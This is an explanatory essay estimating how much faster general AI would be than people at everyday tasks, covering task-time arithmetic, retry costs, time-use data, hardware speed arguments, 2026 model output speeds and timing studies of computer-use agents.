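# How much faster general AI would be than people at everyday tasks

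## What it means to do an everyday task faster

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks a person can, and physical tasks when it has a body. People who forecast it often expect it to do everyday activities much faster than people do, but their estimates vary widely. METR, an AI-testing organisation, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps) are typically several times faster than skilled people on the software tasks they complete. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects future "powerful AI" to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Another estimate, based on the speed of computer chips, is 10,000 times human speed.

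The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Later in the same essay, Amodei writes in a single sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that they could take ten mental actions for each of ours.

An everyday task is something ordinary people do regularly at home, online or at a desk, such as booking a trip, answering email or folding laundry. Definitions of general AI mostly don't specify how fast it would do these tasks. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system at the top level of generality can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, and having a body adds to generality but isn't required. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It includes speed among the abilities to test, but only on simple mental operations, such as reaction time.

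Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as looking up facts or blurring a picture in a photo editor, a one-hour AGI at online errands, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. The scale measures competence rather than speed because the time limit applies only to the humans, as Ngo explained to a reader who questioned the idea. The AI may take any amount of time, so a system that needed a week to do a one-hour errand better than an expert would still pass. METR's "time horizon" also measures competence rather than speed. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a given chance of success.

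Doing a task "faster" can mean thinking faster, finishing sooner or taking up less of a person's time. Suppose a person doing a load of laundry spends one minute deciding what can be washed together and 14 minutes loading, moving and folding, and the machines run for 105 minutes. The elapsed time, from the request to the finished task, is 120 minutes. The hands-on time, which is the time the person spends on the task, is 15 minutes. Now suppose a household robot does the laundry instead. Its thinking speed (how fast it reasons, not counting acting or waiting) is 1,000 times the person's, but its hands are no faster. The elapsed time falls only to about 119 minutes, so the speed ratio, which is the person's elapsed time divided by the AI's, is about 1.01. But the person's hands-on time falls from 15 minutes to however long it takes to make the request and glance at the folded clothes.

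If the household then buys a second washer and dryer, it can double its throughput, the number of loads it finishes per day, but each load takes as long as before. Adding copies of an AI has the same effect. The powerful AI Amodei describes includes millions of instances running at once, which would greatly raise throughput but would not get a single shirt washed and dried any sooner.

### The five parts of a task

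The time it takes to do a task with AI includes instructing the AI, thinking, acting (clicking, typing, lifting), waiting for other people or machines, and checking the result. Someone who does the task alone doesn't have to give instructions and mostly checks along the way, so handing it over adds work as well as removing it. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) further divides the human's work into specifying what they want, verifying the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces the AI can manage. He counts physical action and waiting in addition to these. Amodei similarly qualifies his own figure by noting that the response time of the physical world or of other software may slow the AI down.

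How much a faster mind shortens the whole job follows from a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers in 1967. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the job as a whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a hypothetical errand takes 30 minutes, 10 of them spent thinking, so that p is one third. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster does that thinking in 0.6 seconds, but the other 20 minutes remain, so the speedup S is about 1.5. An AI that thinks only ten times faster finishes in 21 minutes, for an S of 1.43. Going from ten times to a thousand times saves 59 seconds. No thinking speed can push S past 1/(1 − p), which here is 1.5, so the dispute over whether AI would think 10 or 10,000 times faster hardly matters for this errand.

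The formula applies to a fixed list of steps, but an AI may not follow the same steps as a person. METR attributes much of the speed of present agents to their taking fewer actions. The agents often write code in one go where a person would try and revise, and they need to look up less. Skipping steps raises the maximum speedup, as does clicking and typing faster. The table shows the same errand with a minute of instructing added and the acting done four times faster (all figures are invented).

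| Part of the errand | Person alone, minutes | With an AI, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 0 | 1 |
| Thinking | 10 | 0.01 |
| Acting | 12 | 3 |
| Waiting | 6 | 6 |
| Checking | 2 | 2 |
| Elapsed time | 30 | 12 |
| Hands-on time | 30 | 3 |

The speed ratio is now 2.5, while hands-on time has dropped to a tenth of what it was. Half of the remaining 12 minutes is waiting, which a faster AI would not shorten. The errand also takes 12 minutes only if the person checks the result as soon as it arrives. If they check two hours later, it takes more than two hours.

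The better an AI can guess its owner's wishes, the less instruction it needs. Liang simulated this using made-up figures of one unit of effort for a person to spell out a decision and 0.05 to check it. When the simulated agent could guess nothing, the person needed 1.05 units per decision. When it guessed 90% of the wishes, the figure fell to 0.15, and at 99% to 0.06. Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as any fixed share of the decisions needs the person. This follows from his assumptions rather than from measurement, and he says it might not hold for an agent that can learn during the task. I think the model is fairly encouraging for everyday tasks because so many of them repeat. This week's grocery order, for example, is mostly last week's. The model is less encouraging for tasks that rarely repeat, such as planning a holiday with three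 relatives.

### When an attempt fails

Agents don't always succeed, and a failed attempt costs time as well. Suppose each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability q, and that somebody notices every failure and starts again with the same odds. The expected total T is then one attempt plus, with probability 1 − q, the whole thing over again:

T = t + (1 − q)T, which gives T = t/q

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to money, dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer. For the 12-minute errand above, a success rate of 80% means an average of 15 minutes per success. At 40% the average is 30 minutes, the same as the person's time, and below 40% the AI is slower. In general, an AI that is r times faster per attempt is slower on average than a person who always succeeds if its success rate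 is below 1/r.

High success rates are hard to reach on long tasks. Liang calculates that a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 0.6% of the time when each step is 95% reliable.

The retry formula also underestimates how many attempts an AI needs when tasks differ in difficulty. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) describes a set of tasks, half of which an agent completes with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per task. But nine in ten of the tasks left after the first round are hard, and each hard task takes ten attempts on average, so finishing every task takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task. Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent, OpenHands, on 500 software tasks. One attempt completed 59.7% of them, and up to four attempts completed 70.0%.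 If the agent had been equally likely to complete every task, four attempts would have completed 97%. Each task completed on the first attempt cost about $0.70 on average, and each additional task completed on the fourth cost about $10.

Each of those runs started without any text from earlier attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) covers the case where a failed attempt stays in the text the model works from and makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. If the first try has a 50% chance of success and every later try has a 25% chance, the expected number of attempts is three, compared with two if every try had a 50% chance.

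All of this assumes that somebody notices the failure. Huang's model applies only if a check establishes whether an attempt succeeded before any retry, and at home the owner often does this check by eye. If an agent gets 80 out of 100 attempts right and the owner catches half of the 20 failures, the owner sends ten back and accepts 90 as done, of which ten, or one in nine, are wrong. If correcting a wrong booking takes an hour and a half, each accepted task will need an average of ten minutes of later repair, which timing the task itself would miss. An uncaught failure can also have worse consequences than another attempt, such as a missed train. Writing about work in general, METR (2026) says that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

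### Faster than whom

A speed ratio also depends on which person the AI is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is an ill-defined yardstick, since people differ in education, background and the tools they have. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a mathematical definition of general AI, but someone timing an errand can mostly deal with it by stating who the person was.

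METR's human times depend on whom it tests, which attempts it counts and how it averages them. Its testers are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. METR thinks its times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, where they know the background. It also leaves out failed attempts, and counting those would lengthen the times. When several people succeed at a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root). The ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

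How much faster an AI is than people depends on how their times are averaged. Suppose three people take 10, 20 and 60 minutes to fill in the same form. Their median time is 20 minutes, the geometric mean is about 23 and the ordinary mean is 30. An AI that takes 10 minutes is therefore 2, 2.3 or 3 times faster, depending on the average used.

Ngo prefers experts as the comparison because lay people have so little experience of most tasks. That reason doesn't apply to everyday tasks, since nearly everyone has done laundry and paid a bill. The fairer baseline is an ordinary adult who has done the task before, working in their own kitchen or inbox, because the AI would be saving that person's time. The median time is suitable for comparing typical attempts. The arithmetic mean is better for estimating the hours saved over a year, because occasional slow attempts, such as an afternoon on the phone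 to an insurer, add to the total.

A fair comparison also has to include people's failures. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. If their failed attempts took about as long as their successful ones, the retry formula gives a human time of about two and a half minutes per completed task.

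### Where the hours go

The newest official figures on how much time there is to save in the United States come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025, interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and asked each to go through the previous day. The table draws on the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, which breaks the results down by activity.

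| Activity, 2025 | Hours per day | Travel within it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and related activities | 3.32 | 0.22 |
| Household activities | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| Shopping and obtaining services | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| All travel, for any purpose | 0.99 | |

The last row overlaps with the others because the Bureau classifies each trip by its purpose. The work figure looks low because it averages over weekends and over everyone, including retired people and students. Full-time employees worked 8.1 hours on the days they worked. A government shutdown left the survey without data for six weeks in autumn 2025, and the Bureau cannot say how much that changed the results.

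The survey mostly tracks main activities, so its figures are close to hands-on time. If someone watches television for an hour while the washing machine runs, that hour counts as television. Measured this way, laundry takes ten minutes per person per day.

Only a small part of the household's two hours is spent at a screen or a desk. Household management (finances, paperwork and planning) takes about ten minutes a day, and personal email and messages take about two minutes. An AI without a body could do most of that and some of the shopping. It would need a robot to do the cooking, cleaning, laundry and washing up, which take about an hour and a quarter.

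## The claim that AI would think thousands of times faster

The highest estimates of AI's speed come from comparing brain cells with computer chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron, a brain cell that carries signals, fires at most about 200 times a second. A modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, which is ten million times as often. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

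Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart, the distance a signal covers in 5 milliseconds. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system under the same rule could be the size of a dwarf planet.

Neurons fire so slowly that the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, with huge numbers of them active at once. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Many procedures are hard to do in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before. Long division is an example, and computers are very good at it.

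Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his illustrations. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed is equivalent to about four and a half years. But Bostrom assumes both speeds, and neither follows from the ratio of ten million. An emulation's actual speed would depend on how much computing it takes to reproduce what a neuron does.

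Speeding up a mind can also shorten a single task more than adding copies of it would. *Superintelligence 5*, written for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner.

### A thousand steps per spike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give a more cautious version of the hardware argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They assume that a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, might need to switch 1,000 times to do the work of a single neural spike (one firing of a neuron). They take a fast neuron to spike 100 times a second and a transistor to switch at least a billion times a second:

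1,000,000,000 switches a second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 1,000,000 spikes a second

1,000,000 spikes a second ÷ 100 spikes a second = 10,000

The same allowance brings Bostrom's ratio of ten million down to 10,000 as well.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that the figure of 1,000 transistor switches is meant to show how quickly human-style thinking could in principle happen, using existing transistors as a lower bound on what physics allows. It isn't a prediction of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take. The 1,000 switches happen one after another, and hundreds of transistors may be working in parallel at each step.

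The allowance covers passing on a spike, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence, since biology tends to work in parallel. So the argument supports the claim that a program that thought like a person could run thousands of times faster than a brain if it had a chip that could run all its parallel parts at once. It doesn't address how fast today's AI systems think or how fast the first general AI will.

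### The objection from how language models run

Erdil (2024) objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip does nothing useful in one tick of its clock. On Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. The main operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers. The A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one big enough to use the chip efficiently.

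A language model can't do all its multiplications at once, because it consists of about 100 layers and each layer needs the output of the previous one. With two multiplications per layer, the time per token (the unit of text a model reads or writes, usually a little shorter than a word) is

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

or 50 tokens a second. The model can't start on the next token early either, since each one depends on all those before it. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but that raises throughput without getting any of them an answer sooner.

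Erdil also compares the total amount of arithmetic. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's later H100 chip, although the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. Language models at the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

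That conclusion seems too strong if speed is measured in sequential steps. Bostrom puts the brain's limit at about 100 of these per second. Erdil's model does 200 multiplications per token and generates 50 tokens per second, or 10,000 multiplications per second. If one multiplication is roughly equivalent to one round of neurons firing, which is a big assumption, the model is about 100 times faster than the brain, far less than ten million.

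The 20-millisecond figure also depends on how companies choose to use their chips. If each multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. To reach that speed, a company would have to split the work across many chips and leave most of their capacity idle. This estimate also excludes the time the chips need to exchange results.

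### The replies

An engineer who works on AI chips argued in the comments under Erdil's post that the delays come from sharing hardware. An H100 has about half a million multiplying units, which are reused across a model's billions of connections. A machine with a separate unit for each of 175 billion connections, the size of GPT-3, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The engineer estimated that it could run about a million times faster than the brain. Another commenter pointed out that a single chip big enough for a brain-sized model would cover about two square kilometres, and its clock would have to slow to about 300 kilohertz to give signals time to cross it. The engineer proposed linking thousands of small chips optically instead, but didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower systems that share hardware earn more from the same silicon.

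Another reply is based on power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, a ratio of 100,000. Designers can usually use extra power to run a clock faster, up to a limit. The commenter therefore expected that once somebody works out how to run the brain's computations in silicon, they will be able to run them several orders of magnitude faster. This argument avoids the problem of matching a clock tick to a spike, but it shows only how much room there is for more speed, and working out the computations is still the hard part.

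One commenter agreed with Erdil that dividing clock speed by firing rate is the wrong calculation, but still expected AI to think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The commenter gave the example of a startup founder who has to look up tax law, write a job advertisement and draw up a shortlist of offices. The AI would do each task that much faster, except where it had to wait for other people. Erdil thought something like this might happen, but through better software and more total computing rather than faster individual steps.

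Much of the remaining disagreement was about quality. A commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what an average developer writes. Erdil answered that a model can produce random tokens extremely fast, so the rate means little by itself. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, yet he considered it the faster thinker on any difficult problem. He also denied that a machine able to match people at a task will always be faster at it. He wrote that in 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best humans only with orders of magnitude more thinking time. Another commenter doubted that the programs could have matched people who were given the same extra time.

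The argument resumed in late 2025, when critics called Yudkowsky and Soares's passage an egregious error. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "1,000 transistor operations." One critic took it to mean the total number of switches, which would be far too few, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has around 20,000 transistors. A defender took it to mean 1,000 consecutive clock ticks, with any number of transistors working at each tick. A multiplication takes about eight ticks, so 1,000 ticks allow over a hundred multiplications in sequence. The critic acknowledged this reading but replied that the claim then applies to an AI running on a possibly very large cluster of chips, which is very different from one chip replacing one person.

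Another critic had called the passage utterly false, but withdrew the objection after reading the argument from power and decided the passage was right in its general direction. This critic had already accepted that AI could run quite a bit faster than people, and had objected only to using transistors to prove it.

### How fast models write in 2026

A model's output speed is easier to measure than its thinking speed. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, puts the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026, at 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on its settings. Artificial Analysis also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the largest model from the Chinese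 company DeepSeek.

Specialised chips are much faster. Cerebras (2026), a chip company, reports that it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, with the same weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the same precision as the ordinary version. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon's coding model Ergo generates over 400 tokens a second on the company's Trainium3 chip, and up to 2,200 when a second chip with faster memory generates the output instead. Amazon has offered the faster system in a limited preview since December 1, 2026.

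Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. People speak at about 150 words a minute in conversation and type at about 50. The table assumes three quarters of a word per token.

| Model | Tokens a second | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 45 | 9 | 14 | 41 |
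| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 10 | 16 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 13 | 21 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 15 | 23 | 70 |
| Ergo on Trainium3 | 400 | 76 | 120 | 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 750 | 142 | 225 | 675 |
| Ergo with the added chip | 2,200 | 416 | 660 | 1,980 |

The claim of "thousands of times faster" is nearly true of typing speed for one model on one new system. Leading models on ordinary chips write about 40 to 70 times faster than a typist.

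The specialised chips are faster mainly because they move less data. An ordinary AI chip stores the model's weights in separate memory and has to load them into the processor again for every token. Cerebras explains that adding chips doesn't necessarily help a single user, because the chips have to synchronise after every layer, and beyond some point this takes more time than the extra chips save. Its processor is a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory beside 900,000 small cores. GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer some of the layers and passes only the intermediate results between wafers. At 750 tokens a second, a token takes 1.3 milliseconds instead of Erdil's 20. His 50 tokens a second was therefore a limit of the usual way of running models, but his broader point holds, since even 1.3 milliseconds is more than a million ticks of a one-gigahertz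 clock.

### Why tokens per second isn't thinking speed

A model that writes twice as fast but needs twice as many tokens takes just as long. Users of GPT-6 Astra can choose among five effort levels, which change how much the model reasons and so how many tokens it uses. Artificial Analysis ran the same tests at each level.

| Effort | Tokens a second | Tokens for the whole test, millions | Minutes per task | Score |
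|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 57 |

The model writes at about the same speed at low and maximum effort, but a task takes six times as long at maximum. Going from high to maximum effort adds 11 minutes per task and raises the score by two points. Which effort level to use when measuring the model's thinking speed depends on how good an answer the user needs, and low effort is probably enough for a shopping list.

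The minutes per task are close to pure thinking and writing time. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines them as output tokens divided by output speed, which excludes time spent waiting for other software. Agents that finish quickly often do so by writing less. The quickest model by this measure is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at low effort, with 0.6 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 37 minutes per task, with a score of 46. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 in 3.1 minutes and 52 in 6.6, so it reaches about the same quality as Kimi in perhaps a tenth of the time.

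Faster writing also doesn't speed up the whole task by the same factor. In Cerebras' own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster on its chips than on OpenAI's standard service. On difficult exam questions, where the model's own computation takes most of the time, the gain was 6.9 times. If the standard service writes 50 to 80 tokens a second, like the ordinary services above, the model wrote tokens 9 to 15 times faster on Cerebras' chips. Time spent running tools presumably explains some of the difference.

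Counting words is an even worse way to measure how fast people think. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may think silently for a minute and then write down one word, so their output of one word a minute doesn't reflect how much they were thinking.

### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure human speed in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on words. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist hits about ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. The result is similar for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so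 memorising one takes about 65 bits. An expert memorises it in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second.

By the same method, an AI that produces 50 tokens a second produces about 225 bits a second, or 22 times the human rate, assuming one bit per character and six characters per word, counting the space. At 750 tokens a second, it produces about 340 times the human rate.

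Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in *Nature Neuroscience* (2025) that the estimate that the brain works at 10 bits a second is too low, because it leaves out the continuous control of the body. This matters for housework. Deciding how to fold a towel takes a few bits, but guiding two hands through loose cloth takes many more, and people do it while talking about something else.

The estimate is also a problem for comparisons with AI because it counts the information in what a person does but leaves out the work of choosing it. The crossword solver's minute of thought counts as a few bits, while three pages of reasoning written by a model before it gives the same answer count as thousands. The figure of 22 times is therefore better read as a comparison of output than of thought.

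### Forecasts and what has happened since

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast that a leading language model in 2030 would think about five times as fast as a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He measured speed in words per minute and assumed that people think at 380 words per minute. He also estimated that paying five times as much for each unit of computation could raise the model's speed to 125 times that of a person.

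By that measure, the four models in the table that run on ordinary services are already 5 to 9 times faster than a person. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras is about 89 times faster, and Ergo at its fastest is about 260 times faster. Steinhardt's central estimate for 2030 was therefore reasonable or a little low, and customers can now pay extra for speed, as he suggested. But ordinary output speeds have barely changed since Erdil calculated 50 tokens a second in early 2024, and the models have improved mostly in what they can do with their tokens.

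In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a powerful AI that would absorb information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Writing speed tests only part of that claim. Current models on ordinary chips write 14 to 23 times as fast as people speak, which is near the bottom of his range. By METR's measurements, they finish software tasks only several times as fast as people. If Cerebras' 5.6-fold speedup carried over to those tasks, a model that was four times as fast as people would become about 22 times as fast. That seems possible for work that is mostly reasoning and writing code, but less likely for errands that involve a lot of waiting.

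None of these forecasts comes near 10,000 times. They are based on how language models run, so for the next few years they are a better guide than the hardware argument, which is based on what a chip could do with a program and a design that don't exist yet. The forecasts could become too low if specialised chips keep improving or if someone finds a way for models to reason in far fewer sequential steps.

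### The world in slow motion

Bostrom uses a falling teacup to illustrate a mind 10,000 times faster than a human's, in a passage that Milan also quotes. A friend drops the cup, and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet over several hours while the friend's face slowly shows dismay. The mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, since a fall of 1.2 metres takes half a second, which would feel like nearly an hour and a half. At 100 times human speed the fall would seem to last 50 seconds, and at ten times, five seconds.

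The analogy shows well how much thinking could fit between two human actions, but it leaves out that the fast mind also has to wait for everything else. At 10,000 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take almost three hours, and the 105 minutes that a washer and dryer run would feel like two years. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's own suggestion that such a mind might cope by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world, but neither would make the laundry finish sooner. *Superintelligence 6* describes how the writer Kevin Kelly applies the same limit, familiar from Amdahl's law, to technological progress.

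Seeing and moving also take time. A camera that records 30 frames a second would deliver a new picture every five and a half minutes of the fast mind's time. The mind would have to plan each movement of a robot arm around a motor that hardly seemed to turn. The chip engineer who thought a millionfold speedup was possible made the same point, and added that such a speed wouldn't be useful for a robot.

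Current AI systems also don't continuously process what is happening around them, as the mind in the story does. A language model runs when it is given input, so it usually isn't running while an agent waits for a page to load. It can also be slow to start. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra takes about three seconds to begin its answer at low effort and more than three minutes at maximum effort, long after the teacup in the story would have landed.

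## Short and long tasks on a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI agent that works a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It needs no special connection to each program, so in principle it can do whatever an ordinary user can do on the same machine. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version of the agent's loop. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to a language model, along with the user's instruction and a record of the earlier rounds. The model replies with one or more actions, such as clicking at a point 640 pixels across and 400 down and then typing a word. The agent carries out the actions, takes another screenshot and starts the next round. It stops when the model replies that the task is complete, or after a maximum of 500 rounds.

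The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop with a web browser, an email program, an office suite, an image editor and a few other programs. One task is to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. A program then checks the files and settings to see whether the agent followed the instruction. People complete about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task.

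### Twelve minutes to double-space two paragraphs

In 2025, computer-use agents were far slower than people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user under 30 seconds. The agent's speed was therefore at most about 0.04 times the user's.

One study timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. At each step, Agent S2 called a large model to plan the next action, a smaller model to find the right spot on the screen, and the large model again to judge from a new screenshot whether the action had worked. Planning and judging took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the program, while clicking, typing and taking screenshots took 2% to 5%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each model call included the screenshots and notes from all the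 earlier steps. Setting up a user account with access to a single folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes.

Faster model calls alone would not have made the agent as fast as a person. In the word processor, the agent spent 91% of its time planning and judging. If a 12-minute task had that split, it would still take about 64 seconds with instant planning and judging, twice as long as a person needs.

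Agents also took more steps than necessary. For *OSWorld-Human*, two computer science students worked out an efficient route through each of the 369 tasks by hand. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as these routes required, and a later conference version of the paper gives a range of 2.7 to 4.3. An agent could often plan several actions from one screenshot. For example, it could click a spreadsheet cell, type a formula and fill the column, because everything it needed was visible from the start. An average spreadsheet task needed 13.6 actions but only 5.9 screenshots.

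### Two-minute tasks in 2026

By September 2026 the best agents were slightly faster than people on the same kind of task. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, effort level and connecting software on identical virtual machines. They timed each agent from when it received the instruction until it finished or reached its limit, including any time it spent waiting. They didn't count the time needed to set up the machine, start the agent or check the result, or the time a person would spend giving the instruction.

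GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs of the whole test. That is about 1.3 times as fast as the human median of 112 seconds. Most of the other agents were slower than people, and only eight of the 56 combinations averaged less than 112 seconds. Kimi K3 scored 89.6% at maximum effort but took 444 seconds per task.

The ratio of 1.3 is rough. It divides a human median by an AI mean, and comparing two means would probably favour the AI more. The tasks also differ, since people did all 369 and the agents did 50. Aggarwal and colleagues removed every task that depends on a live website, then chose the 50 to reproduce the agents' scores on a larger set, not their times. When they tested the method on nine other models, mostly slower ones, the average time on the chosen tasks was off by about 31 seconds.

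The AI's score includes partial credit, and its average time includes failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 87.2% of the tasks. It completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the runs, and the other six in none, so retrying would hardly have helped. A user would have to do those six by hand, which at 112 seconds each would raise the average time to 103 seconds per task and lower the speed ratio to about 1.1.

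### Where the 90 seconds go

About 14 of the 89.5 seconds went on carrying out actions and returning screenshots, and about 76 on the model and the software around it. GPT-6 Astra wrote 1,579 tokens per task, including its reasoning, which would take about 32 seconds at the 49 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for low effort. The other 44 or so of the 76 seconds presumably went on sending screenshots, processing them and waiting for replies to begin. If the model wrote instantly and nothing else changed, the task would take 57 seconds and the speed ratio would rise only to about 2.

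Agents that finished quickly did so by writing fewer tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort and GPT-6 Astra at medium effort both scored 89.6%, but Sonnet 5 took 141 seconds and Astra took 90. Sonnet 5 wrote more than twice as many tokens per second, averaged over the whole task, but took longer because it wrote 3.5 times as many in total.

A model can finish a task sooner by reasoning more if that leads to better decisions. At low effort, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. At medium effort, it wrote 4,125 tokens and took 268 seconds, while its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. With little reasoning, the model repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it. More reasoning reduced the number of model calls from 56 to 32.5, which saved more time than the extra tokens took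 to write. A stronger model may not make such mistakes even at low effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, and the extra reasoning roughly doubled its time, from 127 to 250 seconds, without improving its score.

GPT-6 Astra took longer to finish tasks when it received screenshots faster. Standard test software takes two to three seconds to return a screenshot after an action, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a connection that returns one in 2 to 28 milliseconds. This cut the time spent on actions and screenshots, not counting pauses the agent asked for, from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots often arrived before the program had reacted. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another 5.8 seconds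 later. Such extra rounds added 18 seconds of model time per task, more than the faster connection had saved.

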